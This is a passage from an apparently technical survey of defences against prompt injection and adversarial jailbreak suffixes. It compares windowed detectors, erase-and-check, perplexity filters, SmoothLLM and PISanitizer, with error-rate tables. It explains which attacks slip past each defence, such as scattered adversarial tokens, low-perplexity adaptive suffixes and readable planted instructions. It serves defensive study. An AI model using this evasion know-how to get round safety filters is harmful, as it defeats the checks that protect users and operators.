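A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. It is hard to measure how many more, because setting the threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000 (0.025 per cent) requires many clean examples. At that rate, 40,000 clean windows would produce only about ten false alarms. Liu's main test of detection had 585 clean texts, enough for a rough estimate of the threshold for a 1 per cent rate but far too few for 0.025 per cent.

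### A detector tested at increasing lengths

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how false alarms increase with input length. Their detector, DeFuse, looks for planted instructions that tell a model to wait for a later event before acting. It is far simpler than Prompt Guard. It takes a 15-word window every five words, converts each window into numbers with a basic word-embedding method and scores it with a linear classifier. The document's score is the highest window score.

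The clean text came from Hillary Clinton's published emails, cut into pieces of 20 to 2,000 words. The test set at each length had 500 clean texts and 500 with an instruction planted at the midpoint. The table gives the share of clean texts flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold low enough to catch all 500 attacks. The "Formula" column applies the independence formula to the fixed-threshold result at 20 words.

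| Words | Windows in a clean text | Clean flagged, fixed threshold | Formula | Clean flagged, all attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | – | 0.2% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 80% | 13.0% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 99.9% | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 29.6% |

At the fixed threshold, DeFuse flagged every clean text of 2,000 words. But when Szczepaniak and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to avoid all false alarms in the sample, DeFuse still caught 96.8 per cent of the attacks at 2,000 words, compared with 99.8 per cent at 20. Most of the decline in performance therefore came from using one threshold for every length.

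If the detector must catch all 500 attacks, the hardest one sets the threshold. This makes the last column noisy and may explain the drop at 500 words, for which Szczepaniak and colleagues have no explanation. Still, the rise from 0.2 to 29.6 per cent shows that more of the clean texts contained a window that looked more suspicious than the hardest attack.

The length test always put the planted text in the middle, so it provides little evidence about the effect of position. A separate test used 100-word texts and five positions from start to end. When DeFuse caught all the attacks, it flagged between 1.2 and 2.2 per cent of clean texts, with no clear pattern across positions. The highest-score rule should produce this result, because a window's score does not depend on where the window is. The result probably holds for longer texts too, but no one has checked it for DeFuse.

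DeFuse also shows that a detector can catch planted text even when no window contains all of it. Planting an instruction added four windows to each text, so a typical instruction had about 20 words. That is too long to fit in a 15-word window, yet DeFuse detected nearly all the instructions from fragments.

These high detection rates depend on familiar attacks, because the same program produced the training examples and the test instructions. When Szczepaniak and colleagues kept 30 per cent of the program's phrases and sentence patterns out of training and tested only on those, DeFuse caught 88 per cent of attacks and flagged 4.7 per cent of clean texts, all around 100 words long. They did not test it against an attacker who rewords the instruction to avoid detection.

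### Errors that come in clusters

The false alarm rates in the DeFuse test are below the formula's predictions at nearly every length, as expected if a false alarm in one window makes another in the same document more likely. Most words appear in three of DeFuse's overlapping windows, so one suspicious phrase can trigger all three. With 512-token windows and a stride of 256, most tokens appear in two windows.

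Windows from one document also share an author, a subject and a format, and format has a large effect on false alarms. Liu found that the second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 30.1 per cent of clean tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated office and travel environment for testing agents. These outputs are structured records with field names. When Liu removed the field names, another detector, PIGuard, flagged 6.7 per cent of clean outputs instead of 20.0 per cent, and caught 74.3 per cent of attacks instead of 73.1 per cent.

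False alarms affect fewer documents if they concentrate in those whose format tends to trigger them. A document's false positive rate is *a* if all its windows fail together, and *m* times *a* if no two windows ever do. For 40 windows and *a* = 1 per cent, the true rate must therefore lie between 1 and 40 per cent. The independence formula gives 33 per cent, near the upper end of that range.

Agent tasks offer another check on whether a detector's errors are independent, because one flagged tool output can stop a whole task, just as one flagged window can block a whole document. The AgentDojo tasks in Liu's test had 3.5 outputs on average. If errors were independent, Protect AI's second version would have stopped about 71 per cent of clean tasks, PIGuard about 71 per cent and the first Prompt Guard about 74 per cent. They stopped 69, 60 and 54 per cent respectively. Some of the gap arises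 because tasks differ in their number of outputs, but the clustering of errors in certain tasks probably explains much of it for PIGuard and Prompt Guard.

The splitting test on guard models supports the same conclusion. Using 64-word pieces instead of 512-word pieces gave the models eight times as many chances to produce a false positive. If errors were independent and the rate per piece had stayed the same, the overall false positive rate would have risen from 30 to 94 per cent, but it rose only to 64 per cent.

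Assuming independence is therefore somewhat pessimistic in practice. The assumption matters less for choosing a cautious threshold, because the document's error rate can never exceed *m* times *a*, however the errors are related. With 40 windows, a rate of 0.025 per cent per window keeps the document's rate at or below 1 per cent.

The larger practical difficulty is that *a* itself changes with the kind of text. Szczepaniak and colleagues set DeFuse's threshold to flag 5 per cent of clean emails from the Enron collection, then ran it on other full-length texts. It flagged 46 per cent of Wikipedia articles and 84 per cent of government reports, which typically had 1,335 windows against 38 for the emails. They attribute the higher rates to the number of windows rather than the kind of text. Length is clearly the main cause, but when they cut all the texts to 100 words and recalibrated, the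 rate still ranged from 3.6 per cent on Enron emails to 8.5 per cent on Wikipedia.

A developer can avoid the formula by calibrating the threshold on complete clean documents of the length and type the application will handle. The highest score in each document already reflects any clustering. If lengths vary widely, the detector needs a separate threshold for each length range.

### Results on agents' tool outputs

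Even with a well-chosen threshold, a windowed detector can be no better than how well it classifies a single window. Liu's comparison is the best recent evidence on single-window performance, because most tool outputs are short records, lists or confirmations that need little or no splitting.

Liu obtained clean outputs by replaying the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without a language model. He then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls and counted an output as attacked if it differed from the clean one. He did the same with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, planting the attacks in product names. He also used emails, tables and code from BIPIA, the earlier benchmark by Yi and colleagues.

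The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught when the threshold flags 1 per cent of clean texts in the same set.

| Detector | Window | Rest of a long input | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | Ignored | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
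| Wolf Defender | 2,048 | Ignored | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 512 | Separate segments | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | Overlapping windows | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 512 | Separate segments | 31.9% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 512 | Ignored | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 512 | Ignored | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

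A detector's false alarm rate was fairly predictable from one agent benchmark to the other, but its detection rate was not. Sheltron did badly on AgentDojo and very well on τ-bench. PIGuard caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo, though it was the best of all the detectors on BIPIA.

Liu traces this to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including many of the same clean emails. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, without a tool output around them. Having seen these attacks in training did not help PIGuard detect them inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1 per cent of the τ-bench outputs that contained one of them and 55.8 per cent of the outputs with an attack it had never seen.

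A window cut from page ten of a report may begin in the middle of a sentence and contain 450 tokens of ordinary prose around the planted text. Training on short, complete prompts gives a detector few examples like this, so a good score on those prompts is weak evidence of how well it will do on a long document.

The two strongest detectors on the agent benchmarks also read only the first 2,048 tokens, about a tenth of the running example. This limit rarely matters for short tool outputs, but to scan long documents, a developer would have to run the detectors in windows and recalibrate them.

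Some attacks get past nearly every detector, whatever its window. In BIPIA, one group of planted instructions tells the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39 per cent of these, and most caught 20 per cent or less.

Such an instruction is suspicious mainly because the user did not ask for it, so knowing the user's request might help. Liu tested this by giving two general models, of seven and eight billion parameters, the request together with the tool output. They caught 54 to 78 per cent of attacks on the two agent benchmarks at a 1 per cent false positive rate, fewer than the best small detectors caught. They also missed most of the unrelated harmless tasks, but Liu had prompted them mainly to look for unwanted actions and did not try other wordings.

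All of these attacks came from published benchmarks. An attacker who knew which detector an application used could look for wording that the detector misses, so Liu treats his detection rates as upper limits.

### Results on long documents

Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on the synthetic and real documents in *LongPIBench*, again using the message from a supposed authority as the attack. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others use a larger language model or its internal activity. In the main test, the researchers appear to have given each detector the whole document. The table gives the range of each error over the four tasks.

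| Detector | Clean flagged, synthetic | Attacks missed, synthetic | Clean flagged, real | Attacks missed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% | 17–53% | 0–50% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% | 63–100% | 0–7% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
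| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% | 0% | 18–74% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% | 0–2% | 33–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% | 46–100% | 0% |

Four of the nine detectors gave the same answer for every synthetic document, attacked or not, so their answers were uninformative. The others did somewhat better. On synthetic papers, Prompt Guard 1 flagged 4 per cent of the clean ones and missed 62 per cent of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks but flagged 75 per cent of the clean papers, which would make it useless for blocking documents automatically. PIShield had the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms. It raised no false alarms on any task, but it missed 85 per cent of the attacks in synthetic emails.

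Length is not the only reason for these failures. The DistilBERT classifier appears to be a model that Liu left out of his comparison because it flagged every clean passage he took from software README files. None of those passages was longer than 220 words. The model also flagged a plain remark about nice weather.

Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier may have failed for the opposite reason. The planted text in the main experiments seems to have been at the end of each document. A detector that reads only the first 512 tokens would not have reached it, and would have flagged nothing if the first page looked harmless. Reading further might not have helped much, though, because Protect AI's second version also caught under 1 per cent of attacks on both AgentDojo and BIPIA at a low false positive rate.

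The Prompt Guard results are harder to reconcile with the other study. In Liu's tests the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary passages and less than 1 per cent of tool outputs. At 0.1 per cent per window, a detector reading 40 windows would raise false alarms on about 4 per cent of clean documents. The 75 per cent in *LongPIBench* would require it to flag more than 3 per cent of windows. The first Prompt Guard shows the opposite pattern, with many false alarms on AgentDojo outputs and almost none on long documents. Differences in threshold, kind of text or handling of input beyond 512 tokens could contribute. Until someone runs both tests with the same settings, neither set of false alarm rates should be relied on to predict the rate in a new application.

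Liu and colleagues also tested whether splitting the documents into segments of equal length would help. They counted a document as flagged if the detector flagged any of its segments. With longer segments, most detectors missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms. No detector balanced the two well at any segment length.

Halving the segment length doubles the planted text's share of its segment, which makes it easier to detect, but also doubles the number of chances for a false alarm. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the detector separates attacked from clean segments well enough to stay useful at a much stricter threshold.

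### Training a detector on windows

One detector seems to have that ability, at least on web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on browsing agents, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on sections cut from web pages. Each attacked section was centred on the planted text and paired with a matching section from the clean version of the same page. The detector therefore learned from text much like the windows it would later read.

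The detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score as the page's score. The developers calibrated a separate threshold, on whole pages, for each of three formats in which an agent might receive a page: raw HTML, a simplified text version, and the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. At thresholds chosen for few false alarms, the detector flagged 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of clean pages. Its F1 score was 98 per cent on raw HTML and about 90 per cent on the other two formats. Scoring a page took 81 to 213 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

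These results show that a detector can read many windows without raising many false alarms. However, the training and test pages came from the same benchmark. The same was true when PIGuard scored 95 per cent on BIPIA, and it scored 2 per cent on AgentDojo. A test on pages and attacks from another source would show how much of the performance depends on the shared benchmark.

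## Erasing, perturbing and statistical filtering

Guard models and injection detectors classify the text as it arrives. Other defences first delete or change parts of the input, or measure how improbable its tokens are. Researchers designed the main ones in 2023, soon after GCG appeared, to stop adversarial tokens added to short requests. One of them, erase-and-check, has a mathematical guarantee, but the computation it needs depends heavily on where the defender assumes the adversarial tokens are.

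### How erase-and-check works

If an attacker has disguised a forbidden request by adding tokens, deleting those tokens should expose it. The defender does not know which tokens to delete, so Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, try every candidate:

1. Choose *d*, the largest number of tokens to erase, and the places where the added text might be.
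2. Run a safety filter, which can be any guard model, on the whole input.
3. Delete one candidate set of tokens and run the filter on the remainder. Repeat this from the full input for every other candidate set.
4. Flag the input if the filter flags any version of it.

Suppose six adversarial tokens follow a 12-token request, and *d* is 10. If the defender assumes that the added text is at the end, the method checks the full input and ten shortened versions. The version with six tokens erased is the original request. The last four versions have lost part of the request, so the filter may pass them, but the method rejects the input if the filter flags any version.

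Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was Llama 2, which they prompted to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 safe prompts.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Let *P* be the original harmful request, and let *P′* be the input after an attacker adds at most *d* tokens in places the method covers. The method erases each candidate set of tokens separately, and one of those sets is exactly what the attacker added. Erasing that set leaves *P*, so the filter checks *P* itself. If the filter flags *P*, the method flags *P′*.

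Llama 2's answers vary from run to run. For a filter like this, the chance that erase-and-check flags *P′* is at least the chance that the filter flags *P*. Averaged over a set of requests, this gives

detection rate of erase-and-check on attacked requests ≥ detection rate of the filter on the original requests.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the tokens, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer can therefore calculate the guaranteed rate without any adversarial text. Llama 2 recognised 92 per cent of the 520 AdvBench requests, and DistilBERT recognised all 120 that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training, so the guaranteed rates for attacked versions of those requests are 92 and 100 per cent respectively.

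The guarantee's main condition is that the filter recognises the original request, so it does not cover the 8 per cent of requests that Llama 2 missed. DistilBERT's perfect score came from requests very like its training examples, and it would probably do worse on requests in a different style. The guarantee also requires the attacker to leave the original wording intact, because no deletion can restore *P* if he replaces a word with a euphemism.

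The guarantee would be much weaker if the method flagged an input only when most versions looked harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority rule with *d* = 20 could guarantee detection of at most 10 added tokens. They consider the stricter rule safe because users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful, but a third party might have one. If an application summarises 100 reviews together, one alarming sentence in a single review could block the whole summary.

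### What each position assumption costs

The number of checks depends on *n*, the length of the input in tokens, and on where the added text might be. The table gives the counts for *d* = 20, including the check of the full input.

| Assumed place of the added text | Checks needed | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* + 1 | 21 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | *nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + 1 | 1,811 | 199,811 |
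| Scattered | Σ C(*n*, *j*) for *j* = 0 to *d* | about 7 × 10²⁰ | about 4 × 10⁶¹ |

For adversarial text at the end of a prompt, the method erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. The number of erased versions doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

In an input of *n* tokens, a block of *j* tokens can start at *n* − *j* + 1 places. A 100-token input therefore has 100 places for a block of one token, 99 for a block of two and 81 for a block of 20. The total for all block lengths from one to 20 is 1,810, and counting the full input as well brings it to 1,811.

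If the adversarial tokens may be scattered, the method has to check the input with every possible set of up to 20 tokens erased. A 100-token input has about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of exactly 20 tokens. Checking these and all the smaller sets would take about 22 million years at a million checks a second.

Erasing from either end is an intermediate option that would take only 41 checks. It would extend the guarantee to the prefixes that Eddoubi and colleagues tested, which the end-only version does not cover. Another intermediate option, erasing two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens each, would take about 1.3 million checks on a 100-token input.

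Kumar and colleagues measured times that look more manageable, but their prompts were very short. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, the one-block version took 0.30 seconds per safe prompt when it could erase up to 30 tokens. The prompts averaged 14 tokens, and a 14-token prompt has only 105 blocks. At that speed, 1,811 checks would take about five seconds and 199,811 about ten minutes, ignoring the extra time each check would take on a longer text. The scattered version took 28 seconds per prompt when it could erase up to six tokens.

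### False alarms and cheaper variants

Erasing part of a harmless prompt can leave text that looks harmful. For example, erasing the last few tokens of "How do I kill a frozen program?" can leave "How do I kill". As with windowed detectors, each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

With up to 20 tokens erased, the end-only version wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2 per cent with DistilBERT. In the one-block version, Llama 2's errors rose faster as *d* grew, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT wrongly flagged only 1.7 per cent with 30 tokens erased, probably because they had trained it on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe.

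That 1.7 per cent is two prompts out of 120, so the true rate could be from well under 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. ChatGPT wrote all the safe prompts, and the published examples are plainly innocent, such as a request to describe the traditions of Halloween. Real users' prompts would probably cause more false alarms, especially long prompts that need thousands of checks.

Kumar and colleagues also propose three faster variants, none of which has a guarantee. They tested these variants on suffixes of up to 20 tokens that GCG had optimised to make DistilBERT answer "safe". Without erasing, a 20-token suffix reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

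| Variant | How it chooses what to erase | Attacked requests caught | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | Checks a random 30% of the versions | Over 90% | Under 0.03 s |
| GreedyEC | Repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the "harmful" score, nine times | Over 94% | Under 0.06 s |
| GradEC | Uses the filter's gradients to search for tokens to erase, in 100 steps | 76% | Under 0.4 s |

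With a 30 per cent sample, RandEC caught over 90 per cent of adversarial prompts with a 20-token suffix, even though such a sample includes the exact original request only 30 per cent of the time. The DistilBERT filter must therefore often recognise a request that still has a few adversarial tokens attached or has lost a few of its own.

GreedyEC is the most useful variant when the position is unknown, because it can erase any token. On a 100-token input, nine rounds take 864 checks, compared with 7 × 10²⁰ for the guaranteed version. GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4 per cent of safe prompts. But the attacker in these tests optimised against the filter alone. An attacker adapting to GreedyEC would look for tokens that still fool the filter after several deletions, and the method might then do much worse.

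### Why the guarantee does not cover injected instructions

The proof works because the added tokens disguise a harmful original. With an injected instruction, the original is harmless and the scanner has to find the added text. In the running example, deleting the 60 planted tokens leaves a clean document, which the filter should pass. The proof guarantees only that this version is among those checked. The others contain some or all of the instruction in almost as much clean text as before, so erasing makes the instruction no easier to find.

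A developer could reverse the method, keeping one block at a time and deleting everything else. By the same argument, checking every block of up to 60 tokens is certain to catch the planted instruction if the detector recognises it when it appears alone. This would be an extreme form of windowed scanning, and with about 1.2 million such blocks in the 20,000-token document, it would have a severe false-alarm problem. It would also miss an instruction like "Recommend this supplier", which looks normal when separated from the brochure.

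Erasing could still help when an attacker attaches optimised tokens to an injected instruction, because one of the erased versions would contain the document and the plain instruction without those tokens. The guarantee applies if the detector flags that version, but most detectors do badly on plain instructions in long documents.

Harmless padding around a forbidden request also counts as added text. Shah and colleagues used about 20,000 tokens of padding, so *d* would have to be about 20,000. Even if all the padding were known to come after the request, the method would need about 20,000 checks.

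### Perplexity filters

Adversarial tokens look like gibberish, and a language model can measure this without a safety filter. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token *x*ᵢ before seeing it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 50 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter rejects any text above a set threshold.

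Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small early model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts produced with GCG and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90 per cent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Ordinary English was usually far lower, but some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, and many contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

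Adding the prompt's length as a second feature removed most of the confusion, because the GCG prompts contained a whole request and a suffix, while many of the strange ordinary prompts were very short. A classifier using both features caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

Length also causes a difficulty, because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens. Suppose clean text has a perplexity of 50 and the adversarial tokens 50,000, a thousand times as much. If *h* is the adversarial share of the input, and the adversarial tokens do not make the clean ones harder to predict, then

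perplexity of the whole = 50 × 1,000^*h*.

The table applies this to 20 adversarial tokens.

| Length of the whole input | Adversarial share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 50% | 1,581 |
| 200 tokens | 10% | 100 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.1% | 50.3 |

With a threshold of 1,000, the filter detects adversarial tokens only if they make up at least 43 per cent of the input. It works on a one-sentence request but would miss the same tokens in a short email.

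### Perplexity in windows

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests two perplexity filters, one that scores the whole input and one that splits it into ten-token chunks and flags the input if any chunk has high perplexity. An unbroken run of 20 adversarial tokens always fills at least one chunk, wherever the run begins, so clean text elsewhere cannot lower that chunk's perplexity. If the 20 tokens are scattered one to a chunk, each makes up only 10 per cent of its chunk, and the chunk's perplexity would be about 100 in the example above.

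The researchers set each threshold at the highest value in the AdvBench requests, so that no unmodified request triggered the filter. On five small models, the whole-input filter let through at most 1 per cent of the GCG prompts and the windowed filter let through none. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set for testing the quality of models' answers, the whole-input filter raised false alarms on 6 per cent and the windowed filter on 9 per cent. With one model, the windowed filter flagged 16 per cent of these instructions.

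Jain and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate of about one in ten too high for blocking prompts, but suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences. The windowed filter would wrongly flag long documents much more often, because a 20,000-token document has 2,000 chunks of ten tokens, and a single equation, reference list or row of figures could trigger an alarm.

They also tested adaptive attacks that kept perplexity low while optimising the adversarial tokens. With a small weight on perplexity, these attacks almost always passed the whole-input filter. The windowed filter was harder to pass, and the attacks became less effective because it was difficult to optimise for both goals.

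| Adversarial tokens | Attack success rate, no filter | Passed the ten-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% |

The ten-token attack was the most effective against the model and the most likely to pass the windowed filter. If these two outcomes were independent, it would have beaten both about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the 20-token attack. A defender who tests only attacks of the usual 20 tokens could therefore overestimate how well the filter works.

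### Why readable text passes

A plain injected instruction is ordinary language, so a model predicts it about as well as the text around it. Neither a whole-input filter nor a windowed one therefore measures anything unusual. The same is true of a forbidden request in normal prose and of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that passages planted in a search system's database, each partly written by GPT-4, did not have systematically higher perplexity than clean ones. Any perplexity threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean text.

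Adversarial text may raise a document's perplexity yet leave it within the normal range of a large collection. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), adversarial text raised the perplexity of every document it was added to, but none exceeded the highest perplexity already in the collections, which had about 50,000 documents each. A filter that removed the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would also have left most of the attacked documents in place.

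Newer optimisation methods can produce adversarial tokens that read naturally. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that a suffix of such tokens can match the perplexity of a normal prompt. Windowed perplexity may still rise in places, but isolated rises also occur in clean text.

Their detector measures the model's uncertainty at each token, using the application's system prompt as the baseline for normal text. It keeps a running total that falls back after a brief rise and triggers an alarm only if the uncertainty stays high. This suits a continuous suffix, but tokens scattered through a request might cause only brief rises, so the method could also depend on where the adversarial text is placed.

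### Random changes and a vote

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, relies on another weakness of GCG's tokens, which often stop working after small changes. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing 10 per cent of the characters in a suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1 per cent. An ordinary request usually remains understandable after the same proportion of its characters is changed.

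SmoothLLM (2023) makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The main model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or safe. If the share of jailbroken answers exceeds a threshold, usually one half, the vote is "jailbroken"; otherwise it is "safe". The user receives one of the answers that agree with the vote. Unlike the other defences here, SmoothLLM runs the main model several times, and it can return a harmful answer if the attack still works on most copies.

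Voting lowers the success rate of attacks that survive in few copies and raises that of attacks that survive in most. With six copies and a margin of one half, an attack that survives in 10 per cent of copies wins the vote about 0.1 per cent of the time, while one that survives in 80 per cent wins 90 per cent of the time.

The random changes come in three forms. Insertion adds random letters after selected characters, and swapping replaces selected characters (*Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, a 2025 survey). Patching replaces an unbroken run of characters (*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, 2025).

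The choice of perturbation affects how often adversarial text at a given position is damaged. Swaps and insertions are spread over the whole prompt, so they damage adversarial tokens at about the same rate regardless of the tokens' position or the prompt's length. If 20 adversarial tokens contain 80 characters, changing 5 per cent of the prompt's characters alters four of those 80 on average, and leaves all 80 intact in fewer than 2 per cent of copies. A 5 per cent patch in a 20,000-token document covers about 1,000 consecutive tokens and would touch a given 20-token block only about 5 per cent of the time, so most copies would still contain the whole attack.

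SmoothLLM also has a guarantee, but it assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* calls *k*-instability. An attacker can invalidate this guarantee without adding tokens, by finding ones that still work after that many changes. Erase-and-check needs no such assumption, because its proof depends only on what the filter recognises.

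Readable hostile text survives character changes better, because a model can usually understand a sentence with a few misspellings. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes SmoothLLM as effective against GCG but only moderately effective against jailbreaks in ordinary language. It also notes that SmoothLLM's character changes make the model's normal answers worse, and proposes changes that preserve the meaning instead.

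### Moving the tokens away from the end

After scanning positions within a request, Jeong and colleagues built an attack, also called SlotGCG, that spreads adversarial tokens over several places instead of putting them all at the end. They compared it with ordinary GCG on 50 AdvBench requests, with and without nine defences. The target seems to have been Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates after people checked the answers. Two defences in the table act on the main model. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and SafeDecoding favours refusals as the model writes.

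| Defence | Tokens at the end | Tokens spread out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 80% |
| Erase-and-check, end only | 0% | 52% |
| Erase-and-check, scattered | 24% | 70% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 44% | 86% |
| SmoothLLM, insert | 22% | 76% |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 24% | 76% |
| RPO | 32% | 30% |
| SafeDecoding | 8% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16% | 16% |

The proof predicts the end-only result. The method erased up to 20 tokens, enough to remove a whole GCG suffix, and none of the ordinary attacks succeeded. When the adversarial tokens are elsewhere in the prompt, erasing from the end does not recover the original request, and 52 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

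The scattered version in this test lacked the guarantee because it erased at most two tokens at a time and tried only 20 random patterns per prompt, although each prompt had far more than two adversarial tokens. A 15-token request with 20 added tokens has 630 ways to erase one or two tokens, and none of them restores the original. Trying every way to erase up to 20 tokens would restore it, but would take about 29 billion checks even at this length. The rise from 24 to 70 per cent therefore shows the weakness of an approximation that makes few checks, and does not contradict the proof.

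SmoothLLM also ran at a fairly weak setting, changing 5 per cent of the characters in each of six copies of the prompt. Jeong and colleagues suggest that spread-out tokens survive because some can compensate when others are damaged. They found that the model's attention was spread more evenly over the insertion points than with an ordinary suffix, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

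Moving the tokens did not help against the perplexity filter, which stopped every attack in both positions. The prompts were so short that the adversarial tokens made up a large part of each input, and they raised its average perplexity wherever they were placed. Scattering them probably also made the ordinary words harder to predict. Llama Guard 3 let through 16 per cent of attacks in both positions. With three refined versions of GCG, spreading the tokens raised success against Llama Guard 3 by 2 to 8 percentage points, but with 50 requests this could be chance.

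SlotGCG does not try to keep perplexity low, so an adaptive attack with more natural text might pass the perplexity filter. Jeong and colleagues used the perplexity threshold of 1,000, which works only when adversarial tokens make up a large share of the input. Their comparison covers only attacked requests, so it gives no false alarm rates for any of the defences.

The rule for stopping the attacks complicates the other comparisons. During optimisation, GPT-4 checked the model's answers, and the program stopped as soon as GPT-4 classified one as harmful. Without a defence, it sometimes stopped at a weak answer that the human check later rejected. With a defence, the weak attacks never reached GPT-4, so the program went on to find stronger ones. Jeong and colleagues say this is why the spread-out attack succeeded more often against SmoothLLM's swaps (86 per cent) than against no defence.

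Ordinary GCG had the same chance to continue, so this cannot easily explain the whole difference between the two positions. It may explain some of it, because a faster attack has more steps left to improve after a defence blocks its first attempts. On Llama-2-7B without a defence, the spread-out attack needed about 41 steps on average to succeed and ordinary GCG needed about 138, out of a maximum of 500.

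The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Against SmoothLLM's patches, the suffix scored 24 per cent and the spread-out tokens 76 per cent in the human check, a difference of 52 points. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the scores were 62 and 96 per cent, a difference of 34 points.

The paper's abstract gives the advantage under defences as 42 per cent, which is more than the full results show. Across all nine defences, spreading the tokens raised success by an average of 27 percentage points for GCG and 23 to 33 points for its refined versions. The average across only the six tests of erase-and-check, perplexity and SmoothLLM is about 41 points, so the abstract may refer to roughly that group.

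## Finding and removing the planted text

When a scanner flags a document, the application can refuse it or pass it to the main model with the attack still inside. If the application refuses, anyone who can write in a document could stop the assistant from summarising it. Some defences instead delete the planted text and give the main model what remains.

To remove planted text, a defence has to find where it begins and ends, not just detect that it is there. In the running example, it must pick 60 tokens out of 20,000. The model may still follow the planted instructions if the defence leaves too many of those tokens, but deleting too many others may remove the sentence that the user needed. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a defence that deleted every document would have a rate of zero. A proper test also measures how well the model does the user's task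 with the remaining text.

### How PISanitizer works

PISanitizer, which Geng and colleagues released in November 2025, finds planted instructions by getting a helper model to follow them. The helper reads the document before the main model does, and its output never reaches the user. It can be small and open even if the main model is large and closed, and the default is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. The program gives the helper the document and tells it to do whatever the document asks. It leaves out the user's task.
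2. The helper produces a single token.
3. For each token in the document, the program reads how much attention the output token gave it.
4. It smooths these values over nearby tokens, finds the peaks, and groups peaks that are less than 10 tokens apart.
5. It takes the group containing the highest value. If that value is above 0.01, it deletes the group and the tokens around its peaks.
6. It repeats the process on the remaining text, up to five times, and stops early if a pass deletes nothing.

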